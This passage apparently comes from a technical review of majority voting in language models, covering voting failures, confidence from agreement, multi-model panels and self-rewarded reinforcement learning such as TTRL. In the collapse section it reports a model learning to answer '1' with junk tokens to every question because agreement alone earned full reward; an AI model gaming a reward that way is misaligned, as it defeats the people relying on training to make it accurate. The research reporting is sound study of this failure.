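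Accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Suppose a benchmark has two-answer questions, and the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on half of them and a 40% chance on the rest. One sample per question gives 60% accuracy. A majority vote over five samples gives 63%, because accuracy rises more on the easier questions than it falls on the harder ones. With a very large number of samples, accuracy drops to 50%, because the majority answer is right on all the easier questions and wrong on all the harder ones.

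Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, looked for this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small open models answered every question 64 times. Compared with taking one sample, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3% for Llama, because the questions that improved did so by a larger margin. Both models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so this is close to a worst case for voting. In a more ordinary setting, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that on 6.6% of problems the model produced the correct answer at least once but a wrong answer won the vote.

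### Deciding that two answers are the same

Before a program can count votes, it has to decide which answers match. Even for numerical answers, it has to count "18", "$18.00" and "eighteen dollars" as the same. Free-form text is much harder to match. Two essays can make the same argument with hardly a phrase in common, and two medical answers can differ by one word that reverses the advice. A matching rule that is too strict splits the votes for a correct answer, while one that is too loose counts right and wrong answers together.

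Wang and colleagues suggested that their method could extend to open-ended text if there were a good test of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Such a test usually needs another language model, whose mistakes then affect the vote.

Code is easier to compare than other answers because programs can be judged by what they do. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, ran programs from four models on the same inputs, about 25 per problem, and counted two programs as agreeing if all their outputs were identical. All four agreed on 147 of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, an extended version of the HumanEval programming test. The agreed programs passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the most common program on the other 17 problems. Programs that agree can still share a bug that the chosen inputs don't trigger.

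### When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

Developers use the majority vote to pick an answer and the size of the majority to estimate confidence in it. Wang and colleagues found that answers with larger majorities on GSM8K were much more likely to be right, and suggested that developers could use agreement to detect when a model's answer is uncertain. A system might accept an answer automatically if 90% of the samples agree, and otherwise send the question to a person or a larger model.

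Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this on harder questions. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course ran OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on GPQA Diamond and on AIME competition problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each person compared two models or two prompts on the same questions and drew 50 samples per question. Their question sets overlapped, so Ding could check whether an error recurred for different people. The full dataset has 265,000 samples, grouped into 5,300 entries that each hold one person's 50 answers to one question with one model and prompt.

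Ding counted agreement as high when at least 80% of the samples, or 40 of 50, gave the majority answer. The GPQA results were:

| Model and prompt | Entries with high agreement | Wrong majority answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| nano | 50% | 50% |
| mini | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% |
| mini, second group of runners | 59% | 39% |
| mini with chain of thought, same runners | 59% | 28% |

A system that automatically accepted gpt-4.1's high-agreement answers would therefore have been wrong almost half the time. The larger model's sampled answers also agreed with each other more often than mini's did, but its majority answer was right in only 48% of entries, compared with 52% for mini on the same questions.

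Agreement was still somewhat informative. The overall accuracies imply that gpt-4.1's majority answer was right 52% of the time when agreement was high and about 35% otherwise. For mini with chain of thought, the figures were 72% and about 38%, a much more useful difference.

Ding also used a correlation to measure how well agreement ranked entries with correct majority answers above those with incorrect ones. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across the 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, it ranged from only 0.20 (gpt-4.1 on GPQA) to 0.59 (mini on AIME), and it was higher on AIME than on GPQA for every model. A model that can't solve an AIME problem will often scatter its guesses across the thousand possible answers, while even random guesses must overlap on GPQA because each question has only four options.

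Some of the agreement on GPQA came from a bias toward certain option letters rather than from the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, mini's majority answer had the same content after the shuffle on only 35% of them, and gpt-4.1's on 56%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. A developer who keeps the options in a fixed order will mistake this bias for confidence.

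The confident errors also recurred across runners, so they weren't just due to chance in sampling. For 28% of GPQA questions, every runner who tried the question with gpt-4.1 got high agreement among the samples, with at most 30% of them correct. A few of these questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, which makes the model look somewhat worse than it is.

The 48% figure has other limits. The runners wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known version and found the same pattern, with gpt-4.1 reaching high agreement more often than mini (81% against 63%) at identical accuracy. More importantly, gpt-4.1 received no instruction to reason step by step. Wang and colleagues' method samples different lines of reasoning, so mini with chain of thought is the closer test. Its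 error rate at high agreement was 28%, which is still too high for automatic acceptance in most uses.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, stopping as soon as a consensus formed cut the average from 50 samples to 19.8 with no loss of accuracy. Bahuguna drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if it had at least 75% of them, and otherwise voted over 64. This used 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, with almost no change in accuracy. Stopping early on a wrong answer seldom lowers accuracy, because the full vote would probably have returned the same answer.

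### Models trained to reason

Ding's main study did not include models that reason at length before they answer, which are now the usual choice for hard problems. Such models are right more often, but their remaining errors could be harder for a vote to remove. Althoubi tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, comparing each model with its reasoning mode on and off so that training and size stayed the same.

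For each question with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong samples drawn at random gave the same answer. Reasoning raised the average chance in all ten comparisons, so when the model was wrong, its answers were more likely to match. For the larger Qwen3, the average rose from 30% to 49% on MATH-500 and from 61% to 74% on GPQA Diamond.

However, this could matter on fewer questions, because the share with under half of the samples correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors that a single sample would have made, with or without reasoning. Voting can therefore still help a reasoning model, but a unanimous vote among its samples may be weaker evidence than it seems.

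### Voting with different models

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask several models. Liu compared this approach with self-consistency, using 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B wrote for each problem. Self-consistency chose the most frequent answer among the 12. In the cross-model version, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 each solved the problem once without seeing Qwen's solutions, and the system chose the Qwen solution whose answer matched the most of theirs.

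On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.7%, or from 11 problems to 17. Those 17 were all the problems for which at least one of the 12 solutions was right. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 72.6%. On GPQA Diamond it rose from 33.3% to 35.9%, a gain that could be due to chance.

The cross-model method in this comparison uses three more models, some of which may be better than Qwen at these problems. Liu therefore ran a fairer test that compared mixed panels with repeated samples from single models, matching the two for size and average accuracy. The mixed panels did 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points. The evidence that diversity itself produces large gains therefore comes mainly from the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

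Liu's explanation is that different models make different mistakes. The correlation between two panel members' errors averaged 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models, and 0.47 for models from different companies. These are averages over whole benchmarks, where a model's weak spots make its samples fail on the same questions. Liu also derives a formula for the chance that every member of a panel is wrong. If M models each have accuracy a, and their errors have correlation ρ, it is:

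P(all wrong) = the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1

If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on 0.8% of problems. The formula gives 11% if the correlation is 0.47 and 18% if it is 0.68. Using models from different companies helps, but the panel is still much closer to one repeated model than to four independent ones.

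Even when every model on a panel is wrong, disagreement among them can still signal an error. To estimate how often all M models give the same wrong answer, Liu multiplies the chance that they are all wrong by sᴹ, where s is the chance that a wrong model gives the wrong answer that other wrong models also tend to give. In the example with a correlation of 0.47, the panel is unanimously wrong on 0.7% of problems if s is 0.5, but on 7.5% if s is 0.9. In Liu's data, the four models never agreed on a wrong answer on AIME, but they did on 3% of GPQA questions and on 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

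Liu looked at all six GPQA cases. Two were correct answers that the grading program failed to match. In another, every model gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram, which may be as much a fault of the question as of the models. In the other three, the models made the same assumption or left out the same detail.

### Why a vote of 15 models lost to one

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) reached the much less favourable conclusion that majority voting does not help because the models fail together. They gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

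How well the vote did depends on what it is compared with. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, roughly ten points below the vote, which beat 11 of them. Liu's main result compares a panel with repeated samples from one model, not with the panel's best member. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. On HumanEval+, the four-model vote scored 90.9% and the best member scored 93.3%.

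Unequal ability can produce this result even without correlated errors. Suppose three models answer a two-option question independently. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, better than any single model. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the average is still 70%, but the majority is right 79% of the time, 11 points worse than the best model. The models in the Colombian study ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and each had one vote. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that a vote among PaLM and two much weaker models scored 33.3% on GSM8K, while PaLM alone scored 56.5%.

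The type of question also matters. Most of Liu's large gains came from mathematics problems with open answers, where wrong answers can vary widely. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so errors are more likely to match, especially if one wrong option is written to look plausible. Legal questions also often depend on a fact that models either know or get wrong in the same way. Liu's gains on multiple-choice tests were two to three points with Qwen's solutions and 3.3 to 6.6 points with DeepSeek-V3.2's, compared with 20 points on AIME 2024 in both cases.

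Manrique and colleagues also note that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer but voting cannot recover it. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

More modestly, a second model can overrule the first model's majority answer in some cases. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes the wrong answers this corrects from the right answers it makes wrong. On competition mathematics, help from a second model could improve a weaker model, but the results showed no advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

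However, developers need gold answers to know which model is more accurate. Manrique and colleagues could identify Gemini as the best only because legal experts had checked the answers to their questions, many of which were written by law students. A developer with a similar test set should usually choose the model that does best on it, and could then sample that model several times. If the developer has no such test set, a vote among models of similar ability protects against picking a bad model by chance, provided that the models do not share the same misconception.

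## Self-Rewarded Training and TTRL: rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer

If a model's majority answer is right often enough, a developer can use it in place of the gold answer in reinforcement learning, and so train the model on questions that have no gold answer. In *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the questions from their test benchmarks, without the answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) called their version Self-Rewarded Training and mostly used separate problems for training and testing. Both groups saw large gains, but when Shafayat and colleagues trained for longer on one dataset, their model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

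### The training loop

The two methods share these steps:

1. Take a batch of questions without answers.
2. Sample many solutions to each question from the current model. Zuo and colleagues draw 64 and Shafayat and colleagues draw 32.
3. Extract the final answers, and make the most frequent one the pseudo-label.
4. Give a reward of 1 to each solution that matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
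5. Update the model so that solutions with a reward of 1 become more likely.
6. Repeat with another batch, using the updated model for the next vote.

In the duck-egg example, the answers $18, $26, $18, $14 and $18 get rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, as they would with an answer key. If $26 had won the vote, solutions that reached $26 would have received 1 and the correct ones 0.

Step 6 is the main difference from earlier self-training, which took one majority vote and then trained the model to imitate the winning solutions. Repeating the vote lets the pseudo-labels improve as the model does, but it also lets a wrong majority grow, because each update makes the wrong answer more common in the next vote.

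### How the size of the majority affects the update

Zuo and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each solution's reward with the rewards of other solutions to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how much the update raises or lowers the model's probability of producing that solution.

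Let f be the majority answer's share of the samples. Since a fraction f of the rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, the average is f and the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The advantages are therefore:

matching solution: (1 − f) / √(f(1 − f)) = √((1 − f) / f)

other solution: −f / √(f(1 − f)) = −√(f / (1 − f))

| Majority's share | Advantage of a matching solution | Advantage of any other solution |
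|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| 25% | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3.00 |

Training reinforces a solution three times as strongly when it matches a 25% majority as when it matches a 75% majority. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider this a serious flaw, because scattered votes usually mean that the question is hard and the majority answer is unreliable.

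The flaw is smaller than the table suggests, since a weak majority also has fewer matching solutions. The total push towards the majority answer is the share times the advantage, or √(f(1 − f)). This is 0.43 at both 25% and 75%, so a weak majority moves the model about as much as a strong one, when it should have less effect. Shafayat and colleagues use an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a solution matching a 10% majority gets an advantage of about 0.9 instead of 3. In both methods, a unanimous vote gives every solution an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing more from that question.

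### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. These are the percentages of single answers that were correct before and after, for four of their models:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
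| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

AMC is an American mathematics competition that is easier than AIME. The gains on GPQA are small, as one might expect for multiple-choice questions.

The vote itself also improved, with the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples on MATH-500 rising from 66.4% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the model had only learned to give its old majority answer every time, its accuracy would have stopped at 66.4%, but after training even its single answers did much better than that. Shafayat and colleagues also trained the same model on the test questions, and in their runs the vote improved only modestly.

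Part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average solution length fell from about 2,300 tokens to about 620. Zuo and colleagues cut solutions off at 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have reached the limit before finishing or failed to state a final answer. Rewarding agreement fixes both problems quickly, whichever answer gets the most votes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, also point out that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Llama's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is therefore a safer guide to how much the vote helps.

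Zuo and colleagues were surprised that the method worked on AIME, where only 37% of the first pseudo-labels were right. They attribute this to "lucky hits", in which a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 because it differs from the pseudo-label, even though the pseudo-label is also wrong. Suppose 20 samples contain one correct answer, three copies of the same wrong answer, and 16 other wrong answers that are all different. The repeated wrong answer becomes the pseudo-label, but the 16 other wrong answers still correctly get 0. In the AIME run, 92% of the rewards were right at the start of training.

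That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the model initially got only about 13% of its AIME answers right, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time. The few mistaken rewards are also the most harmful to training. In the example, only the three solutions that share the wrong answer have a positive advantage, so the update makes them more likely and makes all the others, including the correct one, less likely.

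Shafayat and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they tested on problems that were not in the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH or older AIME problems and tested it on AMC and two recent years of AIME. Accuracy roughly doubled and peaked at about the same level as it did when training used gold answers.

### One answer for every question

The third training set was DAPO, about 17,400 problems taken mainly from a website for competition training. Test accuracy first rose about as fast as it did with gold answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with gold answers eventually reached, then fell sharply while the gold-answer run continued to improve.

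By step 1,200, the model was answering every question with a few meaningless tokens and a boxed 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1, instead of the correct answer, 8.

This behaviour earns full reward. If the answer is 1 in all 32 samples, then 1 is the majority answer and each sample gets a reward of 1. The reward depends only on whether the samples agree, whatever the question is. Solving every problem correctly each time would earn just as much, but it is far harder to learn. A model that works through hard problems will sometimes give different answers to the same one, so it earns less than a model that always answers 1.

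The collapse is also hard to reverse. Unanimous votes produce no update. If one of 32 samples gives the correct answer and the other 31 agree on a wrong one, GRPO would give the correct sample an advantage of −√31, or about −5.6, so the update would strongly penalize it.

Shafayat and colleagues found that just as accuracy fell, the average reward jumped and the model's outputs became very different from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO as well but remained stable on MATH. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that collapse comes sooner on harder problems, where a model can more easily learn to agree with itself than to solve the problem.

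Accuracy did not collapse when they trained and tested on the same 30 AIME 2024 problems. They conjecture that, with so few questions, the model soon settles on one answer to each and the updates stop. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the model's sampled answers disagree, so the model can always gain reward from a shortcut that works on all of them.

A small dataset is not reliable protection, though. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The majority's average share of the samples approached 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. Because accuracy started so low, nearly all of the pseudo-labels were wrong from the beginning, and the model had very little accuracy to lose.

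Other results in the same paper show heavier losses. On 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, TTRL lowered the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 43.5% and collapsed before training ended. The stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 72.4% to 76.1%. These figures come from the end of training rather than its best point, which is the right test for a developer who has no gold answers and so cannot directly tell when accuracy has peaked.

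### How wrong labels can cancel out

Training a model on its own majority answers can improve those answers, which is surprising because a vote can only return the answer the model already prefers. Wilson and colleagues confirmed the effect on problems outside the training data by training Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on its own majority answers. After training, the majority answer was correct on 13 (20%) of the 66 hardest MATH-500 problems where it had been wrong. Chance differences between two sets of samples would have changed about 7%.

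They attribute this to the model learning from many questions at once. For each question, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would make the rewarded solutions more likely. It adds up the gradients for a whole batch, 256 questions in this case, and applies the sum to parameters that the model uses for every question. With batches of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has very little effect on its own question, and the effect on training depends on how the errors from many wrong labels add up.

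Suppose 100 questions have wrong labels, and each adds an error of length 1 to the sum. The total error has a length of about √100, or 10, if the errors point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, but 100 if they all point the same way. Gradients calculated from gold answers partly share a direction, presumably because better reasoning on one problem helps with others. Their shared part grows in proportion to the number of questions. In the three models that Wilson and colleagues measured, this shared part became larger than the part specific to individual questions at batch sizes between 37 and 66.

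This is different from the correlated errors that make a majority vote wrong, which occur within one question. If a model leaves out the muffins in most of its samples, the label for that question will be wrong, but this does little harm to the batch unless the wrong labels on other questions push the model in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues measured alignment by the cosine between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. For Qwen3-4B-Base, gold gradients for different questions had an average cosine of 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the errors caused by majority voting, the average was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. The first training batch included 76 questions with a wrong majority, and the update from the votes still made correct answers more likely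 on 82% of them.

### The corrected cosine

To compare the two kinds of training directly, Wilson and colleagues had to allow for noise. Even two updates that both use gold answers will not align perfectly if they come from different questions. They therefore split the questions into two halves and calculated three cosines:

- X, between the majority-vote update on one half and the gold update on the other
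- Y, between the gold updates on the two halves
- Z, between the majority-vote updates on the two halves

The corrected cosine is:

X / √(YZ)

It estimates how closely the two kinds of update would align if the supply of questions were unlimited. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X was 0.834, Y was 0.842 and Z was 0.831, so the corrected value is almost exactly 1. The estimate can come out slightly above 1 by chance. The results before training were:

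| Model | Vote against gold (X) | Gold against gold (Y) | Corrected cosine | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.999 | 0.965 to 1.043 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.998 | 0.988 to 1.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.818 | 0.799 | 1.010 | 0.968 to 1.021 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.360 | 0.371 | 0.997 | 0.921 to 1.072 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.399 | 0.438 | 1.013 | 0.940 to 1.073 |

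They then damaged the gold rewards on purpose to see whether the number of errors or their pattern mattered more. In one version, they flipped a share of the rewards at random, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule that applied to every question, choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones. The corrected cosines for Qwen3-1.7B-Base were:

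| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips weaken the expected update without changing its direction. With 30% of rewards flipped, correct solutions get an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.3, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4. In general, flipping a share ε of the rewards multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε. The shared rule, by contrast, teaches the model something false about length on every question, and at a 30% error rate the update points slightly away from the gold direction. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of these solutions, and its errors were as scattered as the random ones.

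The analysis has an important gap when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. All of them then get a gold reward of 0, which produces no update to compare with, but the majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues therefore left out questions on which every sample got the same gold reward, which were 92 of the 256 in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch. Putting them back hardly changed the corrected cosine (0.985), but the part of the update unrelated to the gold direction grew from 43% to 75% of the gold update's length. On a benchmark such as AIME 2025, which a small model almost never gets right, every sampled answer would be wrong for most questions.

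Similar updates also led to different results. After 20 steps, a majority vote over 64 samples solved 77.2% of MATH-500 with the model trained on majority answers and 84.5% with the one trained on gold answers, up from 74.7% before training. At step 10, doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap between the two. Training on majority answers mostly made single answers more likely to match the majority, and did less to make the majority answer more accurate.

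### From scattered errors to collapse

The idea that only shared errors add up fits both the early success and the later collapse. Making the answer "1" more likely is the same change on every question, so it is an extreme case of a shared error. But the idea doesn't explain how errors that start out scattered become shared.

Wilson and colleagues found a hint of this change. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, far below the 0.40 for gold gradients but above the 0.001 for random rewards, so the errors built up slightly faster than they would have by chance. The runs lasted only 26 steps, and they did not analyse the phase after step 15, when the sampled text became much more random. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, so their model peaked on DAPO after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The runs in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* ended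 after about 6,700, so by this rough count the measurements stop about where performance on DAPO began to decline.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, approach the problem from the other side. They model training on a single question and ask which patterns of answers are stable. In their model, agreement competes with exploration, meaning anything in the training that keeps the probability spread over several answers. With a simple form of exploration that pulls the model towards giving every answer equally often, a question with ten possible answers has three regimes:

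- If the strength of exploration is below 0.10, the model almost always settles on the answer that was most common at the start.
- If it is above about 0.28, all ten answers end up equally likely.
- Between those values, the result depends on how large the majority is to begin with. A model that starts with 30% on its leading answer avoids collapse if the strength is above 0.23.

Without exploration, a majority reward falls in the lowest regime, so training normally makes the model collapse onto one answer per question. This does no harm if the first majority answer was right, but it makes the error permanent if that answer was wrong.

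Together, the two papers suggest that training has two competing effects. Rewarding the majority answer to a question pushes the model towards the answer it started with, but what it learns from other questions can still change which answer is most common. A fairly capable model can correct many of its wrong majority answers before it settles on them, while a model that is wrong on almost every question learns little from one that helps with another. This would explain why TTRL helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro and ruined the 1.5B version, although neither paper tested this explanation directly.

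Neither paper fully explains why a model would give one answer to every question. Hwang and Hwang's theory treats questions separately, so it predicts a separate majority for each. Their experiments come closer to an explanation. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered each of 64 ten-option questions with a single letter, training on agreement led it to the same letter on most of them. On some questions, the leading letter changed after the answers had collapsed, which the single-question theory rules out. Evidently, the parameters shared across questions can spread a preference for one answer as well as good reasoning.

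### Repairs that use only the model's own answers

Hwang and Hwang tested one kind of exploration, a bonus for rare answers, on 128 MATH-500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They chose the problems so that the model's first majority answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the model's answers to it were the same. After 200 steps, 66 to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed without the bonus, compared with at most 2% with it.

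The bonus worked only if it was added to the reward before GRPO divided by the standard deviation. Adding the same bonus afterwards left 62 to 77% of the problems collapsed. The standard deviation is small when nearly all the samples agree, so dividing by it magnifies the reward for agreement, and a bonus added later is too weak to offset this. For groups of G samples, the theory gives a minimum strength of 1/ln(G − 1) before the division, or 0.51 for the groups of eight in this experiment. A bonus added after the division has to be about two to three times stronger.

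The bonus prevented collapse but made single answers less accurate, with 36.5% right compared with 48.1% without it. At least one of 32 samples was right on 71% of problems with the bonus and 56% without it. When a separate scoring model picked the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The untrained model scored 60.3%, so a developer with a good way of choosing among samples would have done better not to train on these problems at all. Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a single question, that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, so it can keep the right answer available but can't make it the majority.

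A simpler fix is to take the vote once, from the original model, and use its majority answers as pseudo-labels throughout training. A model that always outputs 1 then earns a reward only on questions where the original majority answer was 1. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, fixed labels kept training stable and gave results comparable to repeated voting.

Wilson and colleagues found a drawback to fixed labels when they applied labels from the original Qwen3-4B-Base to solutions from step 20. The fixed labels were right about as often as new ones (33% against 35%), but the update contained only 63% as much of the gold update, compared with 98% for new labels. These results don't necessarily conflict. The model may learn more slowly from fixed labels at each step, but they may still be the better choice for a long run because the model can't influence them as it trains.

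Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, which they selected by the size of the majority, without using gold answers. Accuracy did not collapse over three passes through this subset, and it reached about the same level as training on the full dataset with gold answers. The average reward soon settled around 0.9, which left little disagreement to learn from. The researchers acknowledge that this may have only postponed the collapse.

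Yan and colleagues keep the hard questions but ignore weak majorities. Their method accepts a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. If the top two answers have 30% and 20%, it rewards no answer as correct. It also penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain, and gives larger rewards to larger majorities.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 samples per question, the new method averaged 49.3% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for TTRL. Most of the difference came from Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems on which the new method reached 41.6%, while TTRL peaked at 14.5% and then got worse. Without Minerva, the average gain was 2.8 points. On AIME 2025, the new method raised accuracy from 16.8% to 26.9%, or about three more of the 30 problems. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the overall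 gain was 1.6 points.

Abstaining helps when the votes are scattered, but not when the model is confidently wrong. The high-agreement errors that Ding found on GPQA would all pass Yan and colleagues' test.

Co-Reward, which Wang and colleagues (2026) included in their comparison, takes the pseudo-label from a second version of the question and rewards agreement across versions. This should in principle expose answers that depend on the wording, but Co-Reward did worse than TTRL in 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It did better in two, both on MMLU-Pro mathematics, and in one of those it still left the model less accurate than before training. The same model answers both versions, so a misconception that doesn't depend on the wording will determine the majority answer to both.

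Wang and colleagues' own method learns more cautiously from weak majorities and occasionally retrains the model on answers that were once unanimous. It matched or beat the best of the three other methods they tested in 24 of the 30 combinations. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 45.3%, whereas TTRL lowered it to 10.9%. It still collapsed on AIME 2025 with the two models that started below 1%. Drawing more samples made training steadier but, as with ordinary voting, could not correct a wrong majority.

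### Repairs that bring in outside information

Early stopping needs a few gold answers. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the answers only to find the step at which accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a developer who stopped there would have kept almost all of the gain. Of the repairs, early stopping probably gives the most benefit for the effort. But it cannot take the model past its peak, and on DAPO that peak was about a quarter below what training on gold answers achieved.

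In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use code to check each solution and weight its vote. A language model turns the solution's reasoning into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's final answer, that solution counts for more in the vote. Suppose five solutions give a wrong answer and fail the check, while three give the right answer and pass. If each passing solution counts as three votes, the right answer wins by nine to five. The rest of the training is the same as in TTRL.

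| Model | Benchmark | TTRL | With tool checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AMC | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 63.3 |

The gains were largest on AIME, where majorities are wrong most often. On MATH-500, they were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

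Running the program adds information that the vote lacks, because Python won't reproduce a model's arithmetic errors. But a language model still decides what to calculate, and it may repeat a mistake from the solution it is checking. In the duck-egg problem, a program that also leaves out the muffins computes (16 − 3) × 2 = 26 and confirms the wrong answer.

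## DeepSeek-GRM and ConsistRM: voting over critiques of open-ended answers

A program can't count votes among open-ended answers such as cover letters, but a developer can sample several critiques of the same answer and combine their scores or verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM (April 2025) adds up the scores, which it learned to give from known preferences. ConsistRM (April 2026) trains a judge on pseudo-labels taken from the judge's own verdicts.

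### Scores from written critiques

In reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses with the better one marked. A conventional reward model outputs only a number, which is always the same for a given response, so sampling again adds nothing. A generative reward model instead writes a critique, and a program extracts the score from the text. Each critique can cover different points, so several samples may provide more information than one.

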